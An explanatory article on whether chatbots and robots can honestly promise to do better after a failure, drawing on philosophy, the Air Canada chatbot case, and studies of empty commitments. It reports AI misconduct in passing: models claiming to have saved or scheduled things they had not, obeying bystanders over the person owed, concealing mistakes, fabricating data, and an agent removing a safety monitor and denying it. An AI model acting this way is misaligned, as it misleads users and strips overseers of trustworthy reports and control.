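The worker's promise to try is true but not very informative. The worker was already trying when the last box went wrong, so trying again leaves the chance at 70 per cent. The worker could avoid the false suggestion by admitting that the last mistake happened despite a careful check.

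Only the forecast gives the partner the number needed to decide whether to check. It has to be based on results with boxes like the next one, since a worker who is right 70 per cent of the time overall may do much worse with faded labels. A forecast can also be evasive if it is about something the speaker controls. "I'll probably check the label" sounds like an excuse made in advance, because the worker can choose to check it. The worker would do better to promise to check the label and forecast only the result.

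"I'll do better next time" suggests that the worker has improved, but the chance of success is still 70 per cent. An honest worker would also have to disclose that nothing had changed, which would withdraw most of the promise.

A speaker may occasionally be right to promise more than the evidence supports. D'Cruz and Kalef imagine a child who won't jump from a burning building unless a parent promises to catch them. The parent should promise, even if the catch is far from certain, because doing so could save the child.

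### Judging honesty afterwards

A broken promise is weak evidence of dishonesty, because honesty depends on what the speaker intended and believed when making the promise. Courts also have to distinguish broken promises from dishonest ones. Beddor notes that the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, describes a promise partly as showing an intention to act. Someone who promises while planning not to perform therefore misrepresents their intentions. Lawyers call this promissory fraud, and Ian Ayres and Gregory Klass examine it in *Insincere Promises* (2005). Failing to perform doesn't prove fraud by itself, since people who meant to keep their word also fail.

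A promise is harder to classify when the speaker means to keep it but has no basis for expecting to. Suppose a builder promises to finish a house by June without having hired workers or ordered materials. The builder may sincerely intend to finish, so the promise doesn't misrepresent that intention. But the client will naturally assume the builder has some grounds for naming June. A builder who knows there are none has misled the client about the chances of success, and one who never considered the question has been careless with the client's money.

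In the warehouse, a worker with good evidence of being right 95 per cent of the time can break a promise without having deceived anyone. But a worker who makes the promise knowing that the chance of being right is only 70 per cent, and doesn't say so, has misled the partner even if the next box is right.

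## Who is bound when a machine promises?

A human worker who promises to pick the right box next time is the promisor, but when a warehouse robot uses the same words, the promisor could be the robot, the company that runs it, or nobody. The company is usually the best candidate because it outlasts any one version of the machine, can change how the machine works, and can pay for losses. However, a company may never learn what its chatbot has promised, and someone who runs a free model on a laptop may have no company to complain to.

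Philosophers have written far more about whether chatbots can make assertions than about whether they can make promises. Many of the arguments about assertions also apply to promises, but a speaker who promises has to answer for what happens next as well as for what is true now.

### The view that nobody has promised

In October 2024, someone told Microsoft's Copilot that an answer it had given "the other day" was wrong and had cost them $130. This was the first message in the conversation, so Copilot apparently had only the user's word for it. It still apologised, asked what the topic was, and offered to "make sure I provide the correct information this time."

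In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) quote this exchange and argue that chatbots cannot really apologise. Their argument also covers promises to improve, because a full apology includes a commitment to reform. They say that apologising is an act, and that to perform it a speaker needs beliefs and intentions about themselves as well as the right words. A chatbot writes "I" because people do so in its training data, but they argue that this doesn't give it beliefs about itself, just as hearing someone else say "I am angry" doesn't lead a listener to
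 conclude "I am angry" about themselves.

Magnus and colleagues add that chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. If a chatbot does better later, that doesn't show its earlier words expressed a decision to change. Some participants in the image-classification experiment who called an AI's promise inauthentic may have thought something similar.

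The claim that chatbots lack beliefs is open to dispute. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that chatbots do much of what people expect of someone making an assertion, such as defending a claim, giving reasons for it and withdrawing it when it proves wrong. They treat chatbots as a borderline case, which they call proto-assertion, a category based on how children learn to assert things. A small child who says "I promise" may similarly be partway to promising, although Williams and Bayne discuss only assertion.

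A better argument for the no-promise view concerns accountability. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a speaker must be open to sanction by the people it deals with. Williams and Bayne explain this to mean that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting bad readings. After enough reports, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to criticism but can't be hurt by it, and few people would say it makes assertions. Training a chatbot on users' ratings makes it responsive in much the same way.

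In an Atlantic article quoted by MIT News, MIT professor Deb Roy writes that penalties for speech presuppose "a continuous agent" whose future can get worse because of what it says, and that language models provide no such agent.

Accountability matters even more for promises, because a promise gives someone the right to complain if the speaker breaks it. A stranger on a train who promises to post a letter may never face a complaint, but blame could still matter to them. If a user complains to a chatbot about its broken promise, the chatbot will probably only apologize again.

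### The view that the company has promised

In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Philip Nickel (2013) agrees that it is "absurd" to hold a computer accountable for a promise, but thinks that someone else can be. He compares the machine to Lisa, an eight-year-old whose father, Bart, sends her to buy whole wheat flour. Lisa chooses the brand and talks to the shopkeeper, but Bart is ultimately responsible for the purchase. Similarly, in what Nickel calls proxy speech, a machine can compose an original message while the company that deploys it takes responsibility for what the message does.

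This view fits many ordinary transactions. When a shop's chatbot takes an order, the customer expects the shop to deliver the goods. On this view, the promise binds the business the customer is dealing with, even if another company built the language model.

The proxy account works less well when the machine says something outside its job. Suppose Lisa, whom Bart sent for flour, also promises to sweep the shopkeeper's floor every Saturday. Bart could reasonably say that she had no authority to promise that. Similarly, an airline that deploys a chatbot to answer questions about fares hasn't obviously authorised it to promise better answers in future. Williams and Bayne object that proxy speech normally has a clear principal, the person on whose behalf the proxy speaks, and that chatbots often don't have one. Someone who runs an open model on their own laptop is both the deployer and the listener,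 so they would have to hold themselves to the model's promises.

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, develops a more detailed objection using an imaginary home assistant, Alexa 2.0, that learns its owner's habits. It gives an owner in Amsterdam the Hong Kong start time for a film, then says, "I promise to be more careful about the time in the future." Löhr accepts that Amazon owes an apology to a customer who orders chocolate through Alexa and receives socks. But if Alexa fails to turn on the oven at six, technicians may find that the product works exactly as advertised, because Amazon sold it as a system that learns from mistakes. Löhr thinks the owner still has a personal complaint, and that no human is the right target for it.

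The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people owe it to everyone not to cause harm, but owe what they promise only to the person they promised. A complaint about a broken promise is therefore personal. A neighbour whom Alexa promised nothing can't complain that it broke its word about the oven.

Löhr is less convincing in treating Amazon's lack of control as an excuse. A manufacturer can't predict which of its light bulbs will fail early, but it can still promise to replace any that do. The "still learning" excuse also applies to few current chatbots, since their parameters usually stay the same between releases. Löhr is right, though, that nobody at Amazon would know about the promise to be careful with time zones, so Amazon might be held responsible for a promise it had no chance to keep.

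### The view that a machine can be bound in a limited way

Perhaps a system with stable goals and memory could take on some obligations itself. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Cappelen and Dever encourage philosophers to remove peculiarly human features from their theories of speech until they find a notion of assertion that fits machines. Williams and Bayne reply that the book neither supplies such a theory nor shows that it would be better than existing ones. Löhr would rather extend the idea of responsibility to some chatbots than conclude that chatbots don't speak.

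One way to develop this view is to make promising depend less on the speaker's state of mind. In *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, Liberman argues that a promise expresses a resolve, and that publicly expressing a resolve binds the speaker as a real resolve would. People therefore can't escape a promise by saying they never meant it. Liberman is writing about people, who can at least resolve to do something, so the theory doesn't show that a machine's words bind it. It does suggest that whether the machine has a sincere intention may be the wrong test.

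Computer scientists already represent commitments in a form that a program can store. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commitment as a relation in which a debtor owes a creditor an action, once some condition holds and within a certain time, unless something releases the debtor. In "I'll get the right box next time", the robot is the debtor, its partner is the creditor, picking the right box is the action, and the next box's arrival is the condition.

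Storing a commitment is no use if the system can't act on it. Tang and colleagues define an empty commitment as a promise to do something after the current reply that nothing in the system could carry out. This is narrower than an empty promise, which can also be a promise to do something possible but no more likely than before. "I'll remember that next time" is an empty commitment if the chatbot has no memory between conversations. If it has a memory tool, it can keep the promise, but only if it uses the tool to save the information.

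Tang and colleagues tested this with 293 requests, such as asking for a reminder or asking the chatbot to remember an allergy. Four fairly small open-weight models had no tools and no information about what they could do after replying. In 45.9 per cent of their responses, they made a promise they couldn't keep or claimed to have done something they hadn't. A much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did this in 4.4 per cent, though it also judged the responses.

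Telling the smaller models what they could and couldn't do nearly halved the failures when they had no way to carry out the request. It made no difference when they had a scheduler, because they often promised a reminder without setting one, as all five models sometimes did.

A machine that makes a promise also needs to keep track of whom it owes. If an assistant promises Ana that it will post a report at noon, she can release it by saying not to bother, but her colleague Ben normally can't. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested language models on cases like this in scripted workplace chats. Smaller models kept promises even after the right person had released them. Larger models, and those that reasoned before replying, dropped promises when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all the models obeyed a bystander who told them to reinstate a promise. These models could repeat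 the words of a promise without keeping track of whom they owed.

Software can enforce some commitments more reliably. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes mathematically backed agreements that AI agents can't break, such as a contract that limits what a payment agent can spend. But the guarantee rests on assumptions, for example that the payment service enforces its own limits. The proposal lets the parties record each remaining assumption, who accepts responsibility for it, and what should happen if it fails. Somebody still has to answer for whatever the software can't guarantee.

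The limited view therefore suits promises to act, such as saving a correction or running a test, better than promises about skill.

### A new model and a thousand copies

Suppose a chatbot promises on Monday to stop mixing up two customers' files, and the company replaces the model on Wednesday. If the chatbot's words didn't count as anyone's promise, there is no promise for the new model to keep. If the company made the promise, it still has to keep it, and replacing the model may be how it does so. If the chatbot itself made the promise, whether it is still bound depends on whether it is the same machine after the replacement.

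*Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses several candidates for what a user is talking to, drawing on a classification by the philosopher David Chalmers. One is the model, the fixed set of parameters that many conversations share. Another is a physical instance, the hardware running the model. A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. A thread is the sequence of virtual instances that carry on a conversation, one after another. The table applies these candidates to promises and adds the company for comparison.

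| Who or what promised | A new model takes over during the conversation | The user starts a new conversation with the same model | 1,000 conversations run at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | A different promisor | The same promisor | One promisor |
| The hardware | Depends on which machines run the new model | Depends on which machines the service uses | Perhaps only a few promisors |
| The virtual instance | A different promisor | A different promisor | 1,000 promisors |
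| The thread | The same promisor | A different promisor | 1,000 promisors |
| The company | The same promisor | The same promisor | One promisor |

Hardware is a poor candidate for the party bound by a promise, because a service can spread one conversation across several machines and run many conversations on one chip. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* discusses Chalmers's comparison to an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on computers around the world even though the shopper has only one cart.

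In the abstract of a talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours the view that users talk to threads, which are "quasi-agents" held together by the memory of a conversation. *Where is the Mind?* instead favours virtual instances, so a new model taking over mid-conversation would be a new individual. It also discusses a more sceptical argument that too little connects one step of a model's processing with the next for anything to persist through a conversation.

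The thread is the most natural machine promisor, because it contains the promise. But a thread usually ends with its conversation, and "next time" often means a new conversation. A saved memory could carry the promise over, if the model in the new conversation reads it and acts on it.

*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) offers another way to link different versions of an AI system. It characterises the system by the commitments it has to uphold, such as a required level of accuracy. An updated system could then count as the same one if it had the same commitments. This suits promises well, but people set those commitments, so the question of who answers for them remains.

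Copies create a further problem because each promise may be possible to keep on its own, but not all of them together. Suppose 1,000 copies of a support chatbot each promise a customer that a person will call back today, and each creates a ticket for the staff, who can make only 50 calls today. Every promise would pass Tang and colleagues' test, which checks only whether the chatbot used the right tool in that reply, yet 950 customers won't get a call today. No copy can detect this from its own conversation, but the company can check the whole queue, limit the number of promises, or hire more staff.

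Mistakes made by copies are easier to deal with. If a chatbot promises Ana not to repeat an error and another copy makes the same error with Ben, nobody has broken a promise to Ana. But Ben's experience shows that her chatbot probably still has the fault, so she shouldn't rely much on its promise.

### What the user can claim

A tribunal has dealt with a case in which a company tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. In 2013, Nickel had imagined a similar case, in which an airline disowned the agreements its ticket-selling system had made one day using old prices.

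*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused a refund.

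Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

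The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false or misleading information that they reasonably rely on and lose money as a result. It didn't decide that the chatbot had made a promise or that its answer was a contract, and the case didn't involve promises to improve. The lawyer Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley's message to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, but expects many similar cases.

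A promise to improve would be harder to fit under the same rule. "I'll do better" is about the future, and a user who has just watched the system fail may have less reason to rely on it. But a more specific promise can imply something about the present. If a chatbot with no memory says it will remember a correction next month, it has already given the user false information.

How much the user can claim may also depend on whether anyone made a promise. Suppose an AI bookkeeping service makes an error and then says, "Next month's accounts will be right." Relying on this, the customer skips a $100 check by an accountant, which would have caught the next error, and gets a $400 fine. Without the reassurance, the customer would have paid $100 and avoided the fine, so the misleading statement cost them $300. If the company had promised accurate accounts, keeping that promise would have meant the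 customer paid for neither the check nor the fine, so breaking it cost them $400.

On the no-promise view, the customer can still ask the company for the $300 but has no broken promise to complain about. The proxy view supports asking for the full $400. If only the software were bound, the customer would have a claim against something with no money. The Air Canada award shows that the first two views can lead to the same payment in practice. The tribunal aimed to put Moffatt where they would have been without the false information, but the damages equalled the discount the chatbot had described.

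### Misleading someone without lying

A lie needs a speaker who says something they believe to be false. If a chatbot isn't a speaker, it can't lie about improving, but a user may still stop checking its work because it wrote that it would improve.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater, in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), argue that even talk of AI "hallucinations" is misleading. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They say that language models can't care about truth and that developers design them to produce text that looks like a claim about the world. On this account, "I'll be more careful" is not a lie, because the model is indifferent to whether it is true. The same indifference means that even the model's correct answers are not honest statements.

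Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, replies that models with suitable guardrails need not bullshit, and that whether one does depends on the individual model, as it does with people. The results from Tang and colleagues fit this reply. A model that makes far fewer impossible promises, or makes fewer once it has accurate information about its own abilities, produces text that depends more on the facts. That doesn't show that the model cares about truth, but a user deciding whether to rely on it mainly needs its statements to track the facts.

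Magnus and colleagues raise a different problem, that Frankfurt's idea doesn't quite fit apologies because an apology isn't true or false. They suggest that a chatbot is also indifferent to whether its apology succeeds as an apology. A promise to improve is open to both criticisms, since the model may be indifferent to keeping it and the promise may falsely suggest that something has changed.

On Nickel's account, a machine can be insincere without having a mind if someone designed it to mislead. In one example, a coffee retailer pays engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass its shops. A company would be doing much the same thing if it trained its chatbot to promise improvement to keep customers from cancelling, knowing that nothing would change.

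Most developers probably don't intend anything like that. They may train a model to be polite and never consider what promises its apologies contain. This looks more like carelessness than lying, similar to Air Canada's failure to check its chatbot's answers. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, distinguishes responsibility for a particular statement from responsibility for building or running a system that can produce harmful ones. The second kind suits a promise that no employee wrote or approved.

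If a machine could be bound by its own promises, its honesty would depend partly on whether those promises matched its plans and records. An agent that wrote "I've saved that for next time" without saving anything would have made a false statement, even if nobody at the company knew. But the company would still be responsible for giving the agent a memory tool and checking whether the agent used it. Once complaints show that a chatbot keeps promising to remember corrections it can't store, the company can no longer call the wording an accident.

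## What can a system truthfully say after a failure?

After a failure, a system can nearly always say something true and useful without promising success. How much it can say depends on what anyone knows about the fault and whether anything has changed since. The table lists seven statements that a parcel-delivery robot or a file-managing AI agent could make, starting with the one that requires the fewest conditions to be true.

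| Statement | Sample sentence | What must be true | Who can check it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting the error | "I dropped your parcel." | The robot dropped it | The customer, or anyone with the robot's log | The system hides an error, or admits one it didn't make |
| Saying the cause is unknown | "I don't know why I dropped it." | The system has no good evidence of the cause | An engineer who reads the log | The log shows the cause, but nobody has looked |
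| Warning that it may recur | "I may drop another one." | Nobody has removed the risk | An engineer who tests the robot | The warning is too vague to act on |
| Naming a step | "I'll ask you before I delete a file." | The agent can recognise a deletion, stop and wait | The user, at the next deletion | The agent loses the instruction, or the user approves without reading |
| Reporting a change | "A technician recalibrated my gripper today." | The technician did so | Whoever keeps the maintenance record | The change is real but doesn't fix the fault |
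| Forecasting an error rate | "I expect to drop about one parcel in 100." | Enough comparable runs support the figure | Anyone who counts drops over many runs | The next parcels are heavier than the earlier ones |
| Promising success | "I won't drop your next parcel." | A drop is next to impossible, and someone will answer for it | The customer, at the next delivery | The robot drops the parcel |

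The order is only rough. A technician can replace a whole gripper without finding out what was wrong with it, so the robot could truthfully report the replacement and say that the cause is unknown. A robot can also forecast future drops from a count of past ones, without a diagnosis or a repair.

### Errors, causes and warnings

To admit an error, a system has to notice it or have good reason to believe the person reporting it. Copilot apologised for a $130 mistake it apparently had no record of. A better reply would have been that it couldn't see the earlier conversation.

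Systems also hide errors. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of models concealing mistakes and making up data. The next month, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), the company said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A developer therefore needs a log that the model can't edit, to confirm what the model admits and find what it leaves out.

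If a system doesn't know why it failed, saying so is useful. An engineer will then look for the cause, whereas an invented explanation may lead them to repair the wrong part. The customer also learns that nobody has fixed the fault yet.

A general warning is almost always true, which limits its value. "I may drop another one" is true of a robot that drops one parcel in three and of one that drops one in 10,000. Nesset and colleagues gave some participants a warning along with the apology, but a general warning leaves the listener to guess how large the risk is. "I drop wet boxes more often than dry ones" is more useful, if the robot's log supports it, because the customer can then wrap the box.

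### A step the system can take

An agent can promise "I'll ask you before I delete a file" without knowing how often it makes mistakes, because the promise is about an action. But it needs a way to pause before a deletion, which the developer can build into the software so that it works even if the model fails to follow an instruction to ask.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a similar example from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models. In the example, an agent pays bills automatically but asks the user first if a payee's bank details have changed.

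That is an easy case, because bank details rarely change and a wrong payment is expensive. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the rulebook's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do when the choice is difficult.

Deleting files is a harder case. Suppose an agent deletes 50 files a day and one deletion is a mistake. If it asks about all 50, the user has to spot the one bad request among 49 good ones, and will probably soon click "yes" without reading. If it asks only about files it didn't create, it might make three requests a day, few enough for the user to consider each one. But it could then delete the only copy of a finished report it had created without asking.

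### Reform and demonstration

Research on apologies treats improvement as part of the apology. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies published between 2020 and 2023 on apologies by AI systems, and divides an apology into twelve components. These include reform, which means expressing a resolve to improve and not repeat the offence, and demonstration, which means following through on that resolve.

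In their example, a café server called Taylor gets distracted by a phone and spills coffee over a customer's book. Taylor expresses reform by saying the phone will stay away so that this won't happen again, and demonstrates reform by putting the phone away. Taylor also offers to replace the book and then does.

Taylor's sentence about the phone combines a step with a promise of success. Taylor can decide to put the phone away but can't guarantee success, because trays tip for other reasons too.

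Harland and colleagues argue that to apologise, a system must be able to work out what it did wrong, explain why it happened, and adapt its future behaviour. To apologise without waiting for a complaint, it must also be able to detect its own failures. They found little technical work on giving systems these abilities.

By this standard, a chatbot without saved memory can promise to do better but can't show in the next conversation that it has. Users can easily miss this because the promise sounds the same whether or not the chatbot can follow through.

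The review also describes two ways an apology can help. It can bring the offender's behaviour back into line with what the other person expects, or bring the person's expectations into line with the behaviour. A robot that says "I drop about one parcel in 20" is adjusting expectations. A customer who hears this may stop sending glassware by robot, in which case the apology has helped even though the robot is no better. If nothing has changed, a promise to improve raises expectations that were already too high.

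Harland and colleagues point out that people sometimes show they have reformed without announcing it. A repaired robot could likewise stop dropping parcels and say nothing. But a customer deciding whether to send another parcel would still want to know about the repair, because a few safe deliveries are weak evidence that the robot will keep delivering safely.

### How many clean runs are enough?

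Suppose a robot has dropped parcels in 5 per cent of its runs over a long period. A technician finds that its gripper is out of calibration and corrects it. The robot then makes 20 runs without a drop.

That sounds encouraging, but the robot would have had a 36 per cent chance of doing the same without any repair (0.95²⁰). To see what the 20 runs rule out, a statistician can ask how high the drop rate could be before such a clean record became surprising. By convention, the 95 per cent upper bound is the rate, *p*, at which *n* clean runs in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

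(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With 20 clean runs, the bound is about 14 per cent. It is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so bringing it near 1 per cent takes about 300.

| Stage | 95% upper bound on the drop rate | Chance of this record without a repair | What the robot can truthfully say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after a drop | – | – | "I dropped your parcel and I don't know why. I drop about one in 20." |
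| Recalibrated, no runs yet | – | – | "A technician has recalibrated my gripper, but I haven't tested it on a delivery." |
| 20 clean runs | 14% | 36% | "I haven't dropped a parcel in 20 runs since the repair. That's too few to be sure it worked." |
| 60 clean runs | 4.9% | 4.6% | "I'm dropping fewer parcels than before." |
| 100 clean runs | 3.0% | 0.6% | "I expect to drop no more than three parcels in 100." |
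| 300 clean runs | 1.0% | About 1 in 5 million | "I expect to drop no more than one parcel in 100." |

"I'll do better" therefore becomes a well-supported forecast after about 60 clean runs, when the bound falls below the old rate of 5 per cent. No number of clean runs supports "I won't drop another parcel". To support that promise, the company would have to change the robot so that a slip of the gripper couldn't cause a drop, perhaps by having it carry parcels in a closed compartment.

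It may seem odd that the bound after 20 clean runs is nearly three times the old drop rate. The calculation uses only those 20 runs and ignores what the technician knows. Suppose the technician thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the recalibration cut the drop rate to 1 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance that it did nothing. A robot with a 1 per cent drop rate has an 82 per cent chance of 20 clean runs, compared with 36 per cent for an unrepaired one. The chance that the repair worked therefore rises to

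0.82 / (0.82 + 0.36) ≈ 70 per cent,

and the expected drop rate falls from 3 per cent to about 2.2. Knowing what was wrong can save a lot of testing, provided that the technician's initial guess is reasonable.

The 300-run test is also difficult for a good robot. If the true drop rate is exactly 1 per cent, the robot has only a 5 per cent chance of completing all 300 runs without a drop. After one drop, it can still bring the bound back to 1 per cent, but it needs about 470 runs in total. The tester has to count that drop, because someone who restarts from zero after every failure will eventually get 20 clean runs in a row from any robot. An unrepaired robot with a 5 per cent drop rate needs only about 36 runs on average to do this.

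All of this assumes that the test runs resemble real deliveries and that one drop doesn't make another more likely. A robot that has carried 300 paperbacks hasn't shown that it can carry a wine bottle. At ten deliveries a day, the test takes a month. Thirty robots with the same repair could finish it in a day, though a different fault in one robot might not show up in the combined figure.

### When a modest statement costs the user

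A cautious statement can lead people to avoid a robot that would now serve them well. Suppose a dropped parcel costs a customer $100, and a human courier who never drops anything charges $3 more per delivery than the robot. The robot is cheaper on average if it drops fewer than 3 per cent of parcels. At its old rate of 5 per cent, it costs the customer an average of $2 more per delivery than the courier, but at 1 per cent it saves $2.

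If the repair has cut the failure rate to 1 per cent, a customer who sends two parcels a day and waits a month for the robot to finish the 300 runs loses about $120. The customer might also never come back, and so never learn that the robot has improved.

The best argument for letting a machine promise is that customers can understand a short statement like "I won't drop your next parcel" even if they don't know what calibration is. If the robot has improved, the promise would lead them to the right decision, even though it overstates how reliable the robot is.

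But an unrepaired robot can say the same thing, and a customer who believes it loses $2 per delivery. With these costs, the promise helps customers on average only if more than half of the robots that make it have improved. A company could meet that condition by allowing the promise only after a successful repair. The robot could then report the repair instead.

The robot can say in a few seconds, "A technician has fixed my gripper, and I haven't dropped anything in 20 runs," and that gives the customer enough to act on. If the technician's estimates are right, the expected loss from drops is now about $2.20 per delivery, less than the courier's $3. The customer can sensibly go back to the robot long before it can forecast a drop rate of 1 per cent, because choosing the better of two options takes less evidence than guaranteeing one of them.

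People seem to respond to such reports. In the image-classification experiment, a notice that the model had been updated restored trust, but a promise did not. The notice was false, so a report can mislead people as badly as a promise can. But anyone with access to the maintenance record can expose a false report the same day, while it may take dozens of deliveries to show that a promise was empty.

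Some customers will still want more than a report, and a company could promise them something it controls, such as paying $100 for every parcel the robot drops. This would cost the company an average of $5 per delivery at the old drop rate and $1 at the new one, so it has a reason to wait until the repair has worked before making the promise. By contrast, the printed promises in Charness and Dufwenberg's game cost nothing to send, and nearly everyone sent one.

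### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers with the best-known published rules, both ask their models to be honest about what they have done and how sure they are.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of the company's rulebook on October 29, 2026. One of the rulebook's five main values is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that followed it would admit its errors and would have trouble justifying an unqualified "it won't happen again".

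According to KIberblick, a model must not claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows that it has. OpenAI also tells its models not to treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so. A model that has been corrected may therefore need to ask whether the correction should apply in future before offering to remember it.

In an earlier version, from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told its models to say so explicitly when they couldn't fulfil an instruction. That is a sensible way for a model to respond to a user who demands that it never make another mistake. OpenAI also told its models to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a file.

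One change in the new version may make failures harder to notice. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI has moved its rule on controlling and communicating side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level. A user could now tell the agent to stop mentioning the files it changes, and would then have less warning when it changed the wrong one.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to convey more or less confidence than it has. It also lists standards of good professional work, including keeping one's word and being honest about one's mistakes. Claude could keep its word more often by promising less, as Hawley's cautious speaker does.

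These documents describe how developers want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Its compliance tests of earlier models included later versions of GPT-5, which scored in the mid-to-high 80s out of 100 overall. A user who needs to know whether a chatbot has saved a correction is therefore better off checking its saved memories than relying on its answer.
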